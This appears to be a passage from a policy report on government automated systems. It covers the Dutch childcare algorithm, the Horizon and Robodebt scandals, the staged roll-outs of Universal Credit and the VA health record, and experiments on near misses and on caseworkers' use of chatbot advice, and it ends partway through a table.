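The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance. From 2013 it used an algorithm to help find fraud, and wrongly accused about 30,000 parents, according to *Public sector 'AI' fail*, a page from the British campaign Rights for Children. The algorithm gave each application a risk score based on statistical patterns, and officials checked those with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, so two parents with identical childcare bills could receive different scores.

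Officials did open the files, so Rights for Children is not quite right that the government had removed human oversight. But the score came without reasons, so an official knew only that the software had rated the parent a risk. Parents knew even less, and had no practical way to find or challenge an error in the data. Investigators also pursued whole groups of parents who had used the same childcare agency, so it is unclear how many of the 30,000 cases began with the algorithm.

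The consequences were much worse because the tax authority could demand the entire year's allowance back if parents could not account for all of their childcare costs. A family that had received €10,000 and could not document €500 of its own contribution could have to repay the full €10,000, whereas a proportionate rule would have required about €500. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until 2019.

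A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that officials had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It also blamed parliament for passing such a rigid law and the courts for upholding it. The government resigned the following month. A second parliamentary inquiry, in 2024, also found failures in all three branches of the state and warned that something similar could happen again.

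The algorithm was only partly to blame, because the law determined what happened to the people it selected for checks. A biased score would have done far less damage if the worst outcome of a check had been a bill for €500, and the recovery rule would have ruined some families even without an algorithm. An agency that evaluates only the model misses the harm that comes from the law.

### Horizon and the presumption that the computer was right

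Horizon kept the accounts of Post Office branches, many of them run by self-employed subpostmasters, and did not score or assess anyone. It sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office demanded the supposedly missing money and took many subpostmasters to court. According to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system*, about 1,000 people were prosecuted and only 50 to 60 of them escaped conviction, so about 94% or 95% were convicted.

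The courts were supposed to catch bad evidence, but since 2000 criminal courts in England and Wales had presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not. Subpostmasters saw only the figures on the screen. The Post Office and Fujitsu, the company that had built the system, held the records that could have revealed a fault.

People at both the Post Office and Fujitsu knew that Horizon had faults. RTÉ reported that the first volume of the public inquiry's final report, published in July 2025, found that senior Post Office staff knew the original version could make errors, but the Post Office "maintained the fiction" that its data was always accurate. Horizon Online, which replaced the original in 2010, also showed gains and losses that were not real, and the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Introduction* states that a number of Fujitsu and Post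 Office employees knew this. The chair of the inquiry first assumed that a third version, introduced in 2017, was much more reliable, but later wrote that this assumption might not be wholly justified.

After a decade of running Horizon, the Post Office still could not recognise an error and act on it. Experience may even have made this harder, because each conviction added a case that it would have to reopen if it admitted the fault. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. It may explain why an investigator believed Horizon in the first few cases, but it is a poor explanation for the conduct of people who knew about the bugs.

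Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report covers compensation and the effects on people. RTÉ reports that 59 victims had contemplated suicide and that 10 of them had attempted it. Later volumes will cover the causes, but they had not appeared by mid-2026. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026), a journalist's blog post, said that publication before September was highly unlikely because the inquiry was still sending letters to people it planned to criticise. The inquiry has heard 298 witnesses and obtained about 275,000 documents.

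### Systems that governments cancelled

Famous scandals are a poor sample of automated systems, just as famous IT disasters are a poor sample of IT projects. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), from the Data Justice Lab, partly corrects for this by identifying 61 automated systems that public bodies had cancelled. The systems come from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States and Europe, according to Carnegie UK's *New government technologies need more scrutiny* (2022). The definition of an automated system covers any software meant to help or replace human decision-makers, so it includes simple rules as well as AI.

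Public bodies dropped some of these systems for failing to meet their goals and others for doing serious harm, as the lawyers Whittaker and Taylor note in introducing the study. The systems also ended at different stages. Rights for Children describes officials who quietly abandoned a system early on, after examining it properly and consulting the public, as well as systems that ended in public inquiries. A court intervened in at least one case, when the District Court of The Hague ruled in 2020 that SyRI, a Dutch risk-profiling system separate from the childcare algorithm, violated the right to privacy.

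Early cancellations are encouraging, because stage gates exist to make them possible. An agency that drops a useless model after a trial has lost some money and probably harmed few people. The list shows that governments can stop automated systems, which readers of the Robodebt case might doubt.

The list of cancelled systems cannot show how often governments stop the right ones. That would require knowing how many systems governments had tried, and how many of those still in use were doing harm. A list compiled in 2018 would have left out Robodebt and any other harmful system that its owners were still defending. The list also includes only cancellations that left some public trace, so the quietest and cheapest ones are probably missing.

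*Governments' use of automated decision-making systems reflects systemic issues of injustice*, a University of Southampton article about the study, reports the researchers' argument that governments are introducing these systems faster than they can put protections in place. The researchers want agencies to prove, before they start, that they have investigated possible harms and that the system works. Robodebt instead made each recipient prove that the system was wrong.

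### Whether they would have counted as low-risk

Low-risk-first adoption depends on somebody judging the risk correctly at the start. All three systems had a harmless description available.

| System | How an official could have described it | Where the danger lay |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | A website where people correct their income records | The department took an annual average as proof of a debt |
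| Dutch childcare algorithm | A tool for choosing which files to check | Citizenship affected the score, and a small gap in the paperwork could cost a family everything it had received |
| Horizon | Accounting software for branches | The Post Office used the accounts as evidence of theft |

Horizon is the clearest case. Branch accounting is ordinary office work, and an agency could reasonably have ranked it among the safest places to begin. The software became dangerous when the Post Office used its figures to prosecute people. A low-risk label that was fair for accounting would have been badly wrong for prosecutions, even if the code had stayed the same.

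The Dutch algorithm might well have avoided the high-impact label under the US rules for a different reason: it made no final decisions. Anex-Ries objected to this loophole.

Robodebt should not have passed. Its output was a demand for money from people who had very little, and anyone who considered what a false debt would do to them would have called it high-risk. But officials told cabinet that the way income was assessed would not change. A minister who read only that description would have taken Robodebt for an existing data-matching programme with a new website.

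The department's long experience made this description more convincing. When the acting secretary briefed a minister in January 2017, the main reassurance was that the method was about 30 years old. That was true in a sense, but officials had previously averaged income only occasionally, usually with the person's agreement and other evidence that the earnings were steady, so they had been picking cases in which averaging works. Those cases provided almost no evidence about how it would work for a casual worker or a student, just as a pilot limited to simple claims provides little evidence about complicated ones. An agency that starts with low-risk AI could make the same mistake if its early results were good mainly because its staff chose where to use it.

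### Whether an impact assessment would have caught them

Supporters of low-risk-first adoption can reply that agencies now have better ways to judge risk, such as the impact assessments that US rules require for high-impact AI. The 2014 comparison with manual calculations and the lawyers' advice were damning evidence against Robodebt, and both existed before the first pilot. An honest assessment that included them would almost certainly have stopped the scheme or changed it radically.

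But an assessment relies on what officials put into it. Australia's budget process already had a checklist that covered legislation, and the Robodebt proposal said that none was needed. The wording also seems to have allowed confusion between a law to authorise spending and a law to make the scheme itself legal. The Royal Commission recommended that future proposals explicitly address whether the scheme itself needs a law to be legal, and attach any legal advice on that question. That would make concealment harder, because an official would have to leave out a document rather than just reword a paragraph.

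Robodebt also had versions of the other modern safeguards. The Ombudsman provided an independent review, the tribunal heard appeals, and complaints served as a form of monitoring. Complaints about debts and data matching almost tripled in December 2016. These safeguards produced plenty of evidence that something was wrong, but they had no way to make the department act on it, and a new assessment form would not have changed that.

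Publishing the rule might have worked better. Within about three months of the full launch in September 2016, welfare groups had worked out that averaging was producing false debts, although the debt notices did not explain the calculation. If they had seen the rule, they could have worked this out before the department sent the first letter. The Royal Commission later recommended that agencies make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and that a public body have the power to audit them. The Australian government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle, and promised a consistent legal framework for automated decisions.

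Robodebt's central calculation was a division, which few people would call AI, so a policy that requires an impact assessment only for AI might never have applied to it. The agency could then have followed every rule about high-risk AI while a much simpler program caused the damage.

A modern assessment of the Dutch algorithm would probably have questioned the use of citizenship as an input. It might easily have missed the recovery rule, which came from law and administrative practice rather than the software. An assessor would have found that rule only by tracing a hypothetical parent's case from the risk score to the final bill.

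Horizon is the hardest case for the objection. Assessors at the start would have examined an accounting system, and good testing might have found some of its bugs. But the assessors would have had little reason to consider prosecutions based on faults that nobody had yet discovered. The Post Office would have had to repeat the assessment when it first used Horizon's figures in court, and again whenever its staff or Fujitsu's found an error that could create a false shortfall.

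## Staged roll-outs: Universal Credit and the US veterans' health record

Officials expanded Robodebt without acting on what its pilots had shown. Two other large programmes came closer to using their early stages as intended, because the agencies slowed down or stopped when those stages went badly, and made changes before carrying on. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) took about 15 years to replace six benefits with Universal Credit. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) began replacing its hospitals' record system in 2017, and most of the hospitals still don't have the new one.

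Both programmes test staged roll-out rather than starting with low-risk uses, because errors in either could do serious harm from the first day. Universal Credit pays for people's rent and food, and doctors consult a patient's record before choosing a treatment. If early stages ever prepare an agency for later ones, they should do so here, because staff did the real task from the start.

### The pilot that kept shrinking

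DWP announced Universal Credit in 2010 and planned to have all 8 million households on it by October 2017. *From disaster to completion* (Timmins, 2026), a history for the Institute for Government think tank, calls this timetable nonsensical. A 2007 review of welfare policy had estimated that a new benefit system would take at least eight years to introduce.

In the 2000s DWP had merged the unemployment and benefit offices on budget and more or less on time, and had introduced a new sickness benefit whose IT worked well. On those projects it had designed and tested a complete system before anyone used it. But for Universal Credit it tried to develop software in short cycles while officials were still writing the rules. It had never done this on such a scale, and its success with closely related work had not prepared it for the change. It had also outsourced so much IT work over the years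 that it struggled to manage its contractors.

The first plan, in 2011, was to run the pilot at four sites and include almost every type of claim, including those from couples, parents and people too ill to work. By 2012 the plan covered only people who would otherwise have claimed Jobseeker's Allowance, the unemployment benefit. The pilot opened in April 2013 at one site, Ashton-under-Lyne near Manchester, and three more followed by the end of July. According to the National Audit Office's *Universal Credit* (2013), new claimants had to be single, childless and fit for work, with a bank account, no caring responsibilities and a settled place to live. The software could not identify potentially fraudulent claims, so staff relied on multiple manual checks. Claimants had to report changes in their circumstances by telephone because the system was not secure enough for online reporting.

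Narrowing the pilot protected people with complicated lives, but it also left out most of what DWP needed to learn about. By late 2012 DWP had largely stopped developing software for the whole country and was working on short-term solutions to open even this small pilot on time. In February 2013 the Major Projects Authority, which reviewed the government's largest projects, found that the pilot's system could not handle large numbers of claims. The government stopped funding further development and sent in the authority's head for 13 weeks to try to rescue the programme.

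In February 2014, fewer than 5,000 people were receiving Universal Credit, compared with the nearly one million planned by then. Most were single, unemployed men under 25. DWP had already written off £34 million of software, and over the following year the total written off or reduced in value rose to about £130 million.

More than 90% of the pilot's claimants applied online, compared with the 50% DWP had hoped for. Five years later, when a much wider range of people were claiming, only 38% managed to confirm their identity online, although DWP had expected 90%. Applying and confirming identity are different tasks, but the pilot's young, single jobseekers were a poor guide to how other claimants would cope with a website.

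### Two systems at once

In November 2013 ministers and officials met to decide what to do with the software the contractors had built. Francis Maude, the minister in charge of reforming government IT, wanted to scrap it and rely only on a new, more secure system begun by a small team from the Government Digital Service, the government's own software specialists. DWP wanted to keep the old system and extend it slowly, to see how people responded to the benefit, while it built the new one. DWP won, and its plan became known as the twin-track approach.

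Running both systems meant that the programme did not depend on a single one, and that staff could start learning before the new one was ready. But DWP's first estimates implied that this would cost £1.9 billion more than waiting for the new system. DWP later recalculated the difference as £244 million, too late for the auditors to check, according to the National Audit Office's *Universal Credit* (2014). It justified the expense mainly by the benefits to society of moving people to Universal Credit sooner, but those benefits depended on uncertain assumptions about how many people would find work.

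Between December 2013 and October 2014, DWP spent £93 million on the old system and only £8 million on developing the new one. The Government Digital Service had withdrawn its staff in January 2014, and DWP struggled to replace them because its top salaries for digital jobs were 8% to 22% below the average elsewhere. The new system fell six months behind. According to the National Audit Office's *Rolling out Universal Credit* (2018), DWP had spent £837 million on the old system by December 2017, when it closed that system to new claims.

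### What the simple claims taught

DWP did learn useful things about running the benefit from the old system. Staff found that they could not legally tell landlords enough about tenants who might fall behind on rent, so DWP began changing the regulations. They also found that few people took up help with budgeting until work coaches started to mention it routinely, and that staff in different jobs needed different training. DWP did not need difficult cases to learn any of this, and the problems would have been much harder to fix with millions of people on the benefit.

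The small scale also limited the damage from a bad software update. Staff had checked every payment by hand until December 2013, when the error rate was below 5%. In April 2014 a supplier made changes that DWP had not ordered and did not fully know about, so nobody tested them properly. Over the next three months, more than 10% of payments were wrong. DWP went back to checking every payment and brought the rate below 5% again by September.

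DWP expected to have 7 million claims eventually. A 10% error rate would then have meant 700,000 wrong payments a month. The National Audit Office estimated that manual checks cost £10 per claim each month, so checking 7 million claims would have cost £70 million a month. DWP learned to control its software releases more strictly, but at that cost it could not keep the manual checks that had actually protected claimants.

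DWP learned much less about complicated claims from the simple ones. By October 2014, about 17,450 single people were on Universal Credit, along with 400 people claiming as couples and no families with children. DWP had expected 3,000 applications from couples by then. It still decided to extend the old system to every jobcentre, but only for single people. The auditors judged that this could help prepare staff and local councils but would teach DWP little about complex cases or the new software. DWP itself did not see learning as the main purpose of the extension.

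Staff did see a few harder cases, because anyone who joined Universal Credit stayed on it if they found a job, moved in with a partner or had a child. These cases came up one at a time, among people whose records staff already had. That let staff learn gradually, but it gave them no practice with people whose lives were already complicated when they first applied.

Alison Greenhill of Leicester told a UK Parliament committee in 2018 that the city had started on the old system in January 2016 and switched to the new one only three weeks before the hearing. She said this limited experience was important for the city's preparations. Three weeks was too soon to know how well prepared Leicester was, especially since new claimants had to wait five weeks for their first payment.

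Extending the old system also made it harder to measure whether Universal Credit helped people find work, because there were fewer places left where similar people still claimed the old benefits. An early evaluation found that Universal Credit claimants were four percentage points more likely to find work within six months, but it covered people with fairly simple needs, in offices that devoted more resources to them. A later study of single people without children who claimed in early 2018 found a difference of two percentage points. The labour market had changed, so wider use may not explain all of the fall. Still, officials who relied on the first figure would probably have expected too large an effect.

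### The new system

DWP had not built a system in-house for 20 years. It hired its own engineers to build the new one, and had to pay them above the normal scales. The engineers worked alongside the officials responsible for policy, security and daily operations. Neil Couling, the official in charge from 2014, has argued that having no contract made it easier to drop an idea that was not working.

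The new system opened in November 2014 in part of Sutton, in south London, with 24 claimants and more than 100 people watching over them. The National Audit Office reported at the time that DWP planned to test it with every type of claim, but Timmins writes that the 24 were the simplest possible cases. These accounts could both be true if DWP planned to add harder cases soon afterwards. By February 2016 every jobcentre in Sutton accepted all types of new claim. DWP began extending the system to the rest of the country only after that, in May, at first five jobcentres at a time.

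The old system had instead reached many places before it could handle many kinds of claim. In Sutton, the engineers could find out how the software dealt with a self-employed parent or a sick homeowner while a mistake would affect only one London borough.

DWP slowed the national roll-out three times between July 2016 and June 2018, partly because of policy changes. The roll-out took three years to reach the first quarter of jobcentres and nine months, in 2018, to reach the rest, which is twelve times as many jobcentres a month.

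DWP had learned how to open offices quickly, but that did not show it was ready to pay everyone properly. In 2017 it paid about 113,000 new claims late, around a quarter of the total, with an average delay of four weeks. The proportion it paid in full and on time rose from 55% to 80% over the year, and DWP did not expect much further improvement in 2018. People with more complex cases were more likely to be paid late, according to Scottish Housing News' *Damning report finds Universal Credit 'may never deliver value for money'*.

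The fastest stage of the roll-out therefore went ahead while about one new claimant in five was not getting the full payment on time. Late payment was common enough for a small pilot to detect, unlike the rare errors for which the 3/n calculation matters. DWP knew the figures but did not accept that Universal Credit caused hardship, because people could borrow against their first payment. Local organisations reported more rent arrears and, in some areas, greater use of food banks. In DWP's own survey, four in ten claimants had financial difficulties, although Timmins points out that many people on the old benefits did too.

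The pandemic then tested the system. Almost a million people claimed in the first fortnight of lockdown, and claims peaked at 18 times the normal rate. The website slowed down but never crashed, and DWP reported that about 93% of payments were on time. It did this partly by moving 10,000 staff to Universal Credit and relaxing its checks, which let in more fraud. Even so, DWP could not have handled this surge in 2013, when it struggled with a few thousand young jobseekers.

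### Who could slow the programme down

Until 2013 the official who ran Universal Credit also chaired the board meant to question its progress. Howard Shiplee, who took over that May, brought in an independent chair, the retired vice admiral Sir Robert Walmsley. In March 2014 the board advised against moving tax credit claimants quickly, and DWP later gave itself two more years to move most of them. But the board had limited influence. When it approved a study of the new transfer plan's feasibility in September 2014, DWP had already sent the plan to the Treasury.

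Couling was the programme's sixth leader in little more than five years. He stayed for a decade, as did the programme director, Ian Wright. In that time, ten ministers served in the department. Couling recalls telling one of them that the programme would certainly fail if it did what the minister wanted. An official who had just arrived, or who hoped to move on soon, would have found it much harder to say that.

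But stable leadership cannot explain the whole recovery. In surveys of programme staff, confidence in senior leaders rose from 30% in 2013 to 75% in 2014, and the share who felt that leaders welcomed challenge rose from 30% to 70%. Couling did not take over until autumn 2014, and during the year of the rise Shiplee was ill and able to work only one day a week. The new board and the fresh start in 2013 probably contributed to the recovery.

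DWP could still delay the roll-out as it advanced, but gradually lost any practical chance of reversing it. The National Audit Office concluded in 2018 that there was no realistic alternative to continuing, even though only about 10% of the eventual claimants had moved to Universal Credit. By then DWP had reorganised its jobcentres and the work of 12,000 staff around the new system. So the best time to cancel a system may come well before most of the public has used it.

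Money also affected the pace. In 2022 the government postponed the transfer of people on Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for those too ill to work, from 2024 to 2028. This was supposed to save about £1 billion, largely because many of them would receive more on Universal Credit. DWP estimated that 51% would be better off, by around £130 a month on average. The delay gave DWP more time to prepare for its most vulnerable claimants, but it would have kept many of them on lower incomes. The government later brought the transfer forward.

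### Moving people off the old benefits

The last stage was to move people who were still on the old benefits. DWP tested the process on 1,848 of them in 2022 and began moving people at scale in 2023, starting with those on tax credits, whose cases it expected to be fairly straightforward. Each received a letter with a deadline for claiming Universal Credit. DWP had assumed in its plans that 3% of households would fail to claim. By December 2023 the figure was 21%, or 31,500 of the 148,700 cases it had closed, according to the National Audit Office's *Progress in implementing Universal Credit* (2024).

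Nearly all of those households had been receiving only tax credits. DWP raised its assumption to 26% for that group and 4% for everyone else. DWP had chosen the tax-credit group as the easy one, but on this measure it was by far the hardest. A case that is simple to calculate can still go wrong because the person never replies, as had also happened in Robodebt's pilots.

DWP was reassured by how few people complained, but the National Audit Office thought this was weak evidence that people were getting the money they were entitled to. Later research found that people with small tax credit awards were the least likely to claim, and that some people had too much in savings to qualify. Still, neither DWP nor the advice charities have a wholly convincing explanation for why so many dropped out.

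Otherwise the transfer went better than most people had expected. DWP had met charities, landlords and councils every month from 2018, and they reported problems early enough for DWP to fix them. It moved the remaining people on Employment and Support Allowance in just over a year. A minister reported only 35 complaints from the most recent 500,000 people to move, though the Child Poverty Action Group documented serious problems for some claimants. By March 2026 almost everyone had moved, nearly nine years later than DWP had first planned.

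### Two explanations for the recovery

DWP may have recovered because the simple cases prepared it for everything that followed. Couling and others who ran the programme favour a version of this view. They say the old system helped the designers of the new one learn how people reacted to the benefit. DWP may instead have recovered because it rebuilt the software, hired people who could do the work and changed how it managed them.

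The second explanation fits the software better. In 2014 DWP expected to reuse only £34 million worth of the £165 million of systems it had developed before the 2013 rescue. The old system had been running for 19 months when the new one opened, but DWP still started again with 24 people. The first explanation is more convincing for the work of jobcentres. A work coach who had already explained monthly payments to a hundred single people would probably find it easier to explain them to a couple, whichever software the jobcentre used.

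Both explanations give too little weight to the staged roll-out of the new system. Between 2014 and 2018 DWP tried that system on real claims of every kind, first in one borough and then in more and more places. That trial is a more likely source of the later speed than the old system, which never took new claims from people who were self-employed or unable to work.

Payment records might help separate the two effects. By 2016 every jobcentre had some experience of the old system, but those in north-west England had dealt with couples and families, while most others had seen only single people. If the north-western offices had fewer late payments than the others when they changed to the new system, that would suggest practice on the old one carried over. The comparison would have to allow for differences in local staffing or rents, which could also affect the result.

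Universal Credit is only a mildly encouraging example for adopting AI in low-risk uses first, because handling simple claims helped staff with harder claims for the same benefit, under the same rules and in the same offices.

### The veterans' health record

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) provides health care to more than 9 million people with a record system that is over 30 years old. It abandoned three attempts to modernise the system after 2001. In 2017 it decided to buy the same commercial product as the Department of Defense, so that the records of people leaving the armed forces would already be in the system VA used. *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* (Harris, 2026), testimony to Congress by a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes what happened next.

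The first hospital, in Spokane, Washington, started using the new system in October 2020. The following February, GAO advised VA not to extend the system until the department had dealt with every critical or high-severity problem found in testing. VA paused for a review in 2021, then introduced the system at four more sites in Washington, Ohio and Oregon between March and June 2022. Users there and in Spokane reported that the system was unreliable and posed risks to patients. VA delayed the roll-out at the next sites, and in April 2023 it stopped the roll-out everywhere except at a hospital in North Chicago that it runs jointly with the Department of Defense.

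The first Universal Credit pilot began with the easiest cases, but this roll-out covered the whole range of patients in Spokane from the start, because a hospital has to treat whoever is ill. VA found out quickly that something was wrong, but patients were at risk in the meantime. Harris does not count the outages or the patients harmed, so we can't tell from the testimony how much harm patients suffered at the early sites or how much the pause prevented.

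The first pause was evidently not enough. GAO reported in 2023 that users were still dissatisfied and that VA was not adequately identifying and fixing the system's faults. VA had also dropped plans for an independent assessment of how well the system worked in everyday use. Without one, VA received more complaints from the four sites that joined in 2022 but had no independent way to judge how serious they were or whether the system was ready for the next hospital.

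The stop lasted until 2026, except at North Chicago, which started using the system in March 2024. VA used the time to make improvements at the first five sites and set targets for measuring them. It then resumed with four medical centres in Michigan. GAO has confirmed that VA introduced the system at multiple later sites without critical or high-severity problems, and has closed its two recommendations from 2021. This is real progress on the problems that testing can find, but users at the early sites also complained about how the system worked in practice, and VA still has no independent assessment of that.

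### Speeding up with the repairs unfinished

By the end of 2025, more than five years after the first site went live, VA had rolled out the health record at only six of its roughly 170 sites. It plans to add 13 in 2026, starting with four in Michigan, and to finish by 2031. If it meets the 2026 target, about 151 sites will remain, and it will need to add about 30 a year from 2027 to 2031.

Such an increase is not unreasonable in itself, since DWP sped up twelvefold, but DWP had first extended its new system to a quarter of its offices. VA would have extended its system to 19 of its 170 sites, about 11%, before speeding up, and 13 of those would have been using it for only a few months.

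GAO has made 18 recommendations about the programme since 2020, and VA had not fully carried out 14 of them by August 2026. These include all 12 that GAO considered most important to later sites. Under them, VA should:

- set targets for user satisfaction and show improvement before adding sites;
- deal with reported faults within agreed times;
- make sure that its training works;
- commission the missing independent assessment;
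- update its cost estimate and schedule.

The number of unfinished recommendations is a rough measure. VA has partly carried out four of the 12, and GAO closes a recommendation only when it has evidence that VA has done the work. GAO kept one on the quality of transferred records open partly because VA had stopped adding sites, so there was nothing new to check. Some of the 14 may therefore be open more because proof is missing than because faults continue. But in several, GAO asks for the information that officials would need to decide whether to continue to the next group of hospitals.

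The cost is also uncertain. In 2022 the Institute for Defense Analyses estimated it at $49.8 billion, made up of $32.7 billion to introduce the system over 13 years and $17.1 billion to run it for another 15. VA has not updated the estimate, although it paused the roll-out for three years and then shortened the remaining schedule. Congressional committees asked for a new figure by September 2025 and did not get one. By March 2025 VA had committed about $13.8 billion, and the system was in use at six sites.

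### What made a stage useful

The two programmes suggest that an agency learns most from a stage that adds only one kind of difficulty. DWP first added harder claims in Sutton alone, then extended the same types of claim to other places. If payments had suddenly gone wrong, its engineers would have had a fair idea where to look. At each hospital, VA introduced a new system and new ways of working for the full range of patients at once. Doing otherwise would have been difficult, because a hospital can hardly use one record system for simple patients and another for complicated ones.

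Unlike Canada with Phoenix, DWP and VA could both delay their roll-outs because most people were still on the old systems. But the delays did not protect people who had already been moved to the new ones. VA's first five sites kept using the new records throughout the three-year stop, and thousands of Universal Credit claimants waited for late payments while DWP worked on the causes.

Managers who stay with a programme can recognise a problem they have seen before. When the rate of new claims rose or a minister demanded an earlier finish, Couling and Wright could compare the situation with earlier stages. The evidence for this comes largely from interviews with people who ran Universal Credit and have reason to think that their long service mattered. They may well be right, but Harris's testimony does not cover turnover among VA's managers, so we cannot compare the two programmes on this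 point.

Finding faults is useful only if the agency fixes them before it expands. DWP fixed the payment errors of 2014 before expanding, but not the late payments of 2017. VA failed to fix its faults before expanding in 2022, but has since done so for the most serious ones found in testing. An agency using AI to assess benefit claims would need to decide in advance what level of wrong refusals or late appeals would stop the next group of offices from joining. If it chose the level after seeing the results, it would be tempted to set it just above them.

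These conclusions rest on two programmes that were not randomly assigned to staged roll-outs. DWP changed its software, staff and management at about the same time, so it's impossible to say how much each change contributed. Both programmes also survived to later stages, so they cannot represent agencies that learned from a first site that an idea was bad and cancelled it.

The Department of Defense introduced the same commercial record system as VA, which makes it the closest thing to a control. It also began with a few sites, opening four in Washington state in 2017, and it finished in March 2024, when VA had reached six sites. The product alone therefore can't explain VA's troubles. But the two departments set up the software differently. The Department of Defense may also have had an easier job, because veterans generally need more health care than the rest of the population.

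## Experiments on officials, near misses and AI advice

Experiments change one thing for some people and compare them with others, so they can separate causes that a history such as Universal Credit's cannot. Researchers have used them to study how people react when a risky decision happens to turn out well, and how well people judge advice from a machine. Both matter to an agency that hopes to learn from low-risk uses of AI. Governments have also run trials of AI office assistants, a typical low-risk use, but mostly to find out whether the assistants save time.

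### Near misses that feel like successes

Levinthal and March argued that success makes managers underestimate risk. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested what happens when the success was partly luck. They asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, but significantly differently after a failure.

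In a second set of studies, people who knew about an earlier near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the chance of failure, although taking more risk could be sensible, since a system that survives trouble may be sturdier than people thought. An agency's risk register might still list a 5% chance of serious error long after staff had stopped worrying about it.

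Expertise in risk does not seem to protect people from this. Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin later studied professional risk experts and members of the public. According to Newswise, a research news service, those who had experienced a near miss with a flood or hurricane took fewer precautions against the next one.

Many errors in low-risk uses of AI end harmlessly, which is why agencies choose those uses. Suppose an AI summary of a meeting records a decision that nobody made, and a colleague who was there corrects it. This is not strictly a near miss, since it could not have caused serious harm. But an official who sees this happen twenty times may well come to feel that AI errors are easy to catch, without having practised finding an invented fact in the file of a claimant they have never met. The experiments make this reaction plausible, although they did not test it with AI or with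 long series of small errors.

### When a near miss makes people more careful

Whether a near miss makes people bolder depends on how they interpret it. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes a later paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, which found that people underestimate future dangers when they interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Dillon's *Close encounters* calls this a "resilient" near miss, because the system seems to have coped. In a "vulnerable" near miss, people see a disaster that almost happened, and they are more likely to take precautions than those who see resilience.

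An agency can influence how its staff see a near miss by what it includes in the incident report. One report might record that an AI summary left out a claimant's epilepsy, but an official noticed and no harm resulted. Another might add that the official noticed only because the claimant happened to phone that morning, and would otherwise have refused the claim. Both could be accurate, but the second is more likely to make managers check other summaries.

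An experiment with real money found no sign that near misses made people reckless. Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019), in *Near-losses in insurance markets*, had 160 people in Germany watch 18 rounds of a roulette wheel with 18 fields. If the wheel landed on one particular field, anyone without insurance lost 18 units of experimental money, worth about €14. Landing on a field next to it counted as a near miss. Some participants stated what insurance was worth to them, and a computer then drew the price at random, so they had no reason to misstate its value. Others traded insurance with one another.

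Near misses did not significantly change how much participants valued insurance when the computer set the price. In the market, near misses made people more cautious, and buyers raised their bids by an average of 0.26 units, or about 20 euro cents. Heinrich and colleagues note that this seems to contradict Dillon and Tinsley, but that the earlier studies used hypothetical stories and had no market in which people had to guess what others would do.

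The result qualifies the earlier finding rather than failing to replicate it. Participants knew that the chance of a loss was exactly 1 in 18, so they could learn nothing about it from a near miss. Officials with a new AI system don't know its error rate, so their position is more like that of the people in the hypothetical stories. The part of the experiment without market feedback also had only 32 people, who each saw about two near misses, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

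How the wheel stopped may also have mattered. In two experiments with 51 and 104 people, Wu and colleagues found that participants felt luckier after narrowly avoiding a large penalty (*On the Counterfactual Nature of Gambling Near‐misses*, 2017). Heinrich and colleagues report that people in that study bet more cautiously when the wheel stopped just before the penalty and less cautiously when it stopped just after. If such a small detail can reverse the effect, uneventful pilots may not always make agencies overconfident.

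### Whether officials trust machines more than people

Early experiments on AI advice in government tested whether officials defer to advice because it comes from a machine. In research published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Members of the public were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

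A second study also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance, from either software or a person, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This tendency to follow advice that fits a stereotype is called selective adherence. A third study, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, and it found no selective adherence either.

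The third study took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That may be right, but they had not tested officials before the scandal, so officials might always have behaved differently from the public in this task.

These studies do not show that people are good at rejecting bad advice. Participants may accept many wrong predictions, but if they accept them as often from an expert as from an algorithm, the comparison shows no automation bias. An agency deciding whether to introduce an AI tool also needs to know how well its staff perform without advice.

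*‘Just like I thought’* describes an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own intuition, and adding explanations did not increase their trust. This suggests that officials may catch a recommendation that looks odd, but will probably accept a wrong one that confirms a hunch.

### Caseworkers with a chatbot

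In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) compared good advice, bad advice and no advice. Between May and July 2025 they recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits, who help people apply for food assistance and other benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules of California's food assistance programme. Benefits experts had checked the answer key.

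The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work without suggestions and 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion with each question. They had prepared right and wrong suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100%. Caseworkers without suggestions got 49% of the questions right. Those with chatbots that were 53% to 73% accurate got 57% right, and those with chatbots that were 96% to 100% accurate got 76% right.

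The researchers measured the effect of a single wrong suggestion on 35 questions for which some caseworkers had received one. Caseworkers answered 38% of these questions correctly without a suggestion, 73% with a correct suggestion and about 19% with a wrong one.

These results can be used to estimate how accurate a chatbot must be before it does more good than harm. Let N be the caseworkers' accuracy without a suggestion, C their accuracy with a correct one and W their accuracy with a wrong one. If the chatbot is right a fraction a of the time, their average accuracy with it is:

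aC + (1 − a)W

This equals N when:

a = (N − W) / (C − W)

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Chatbot accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
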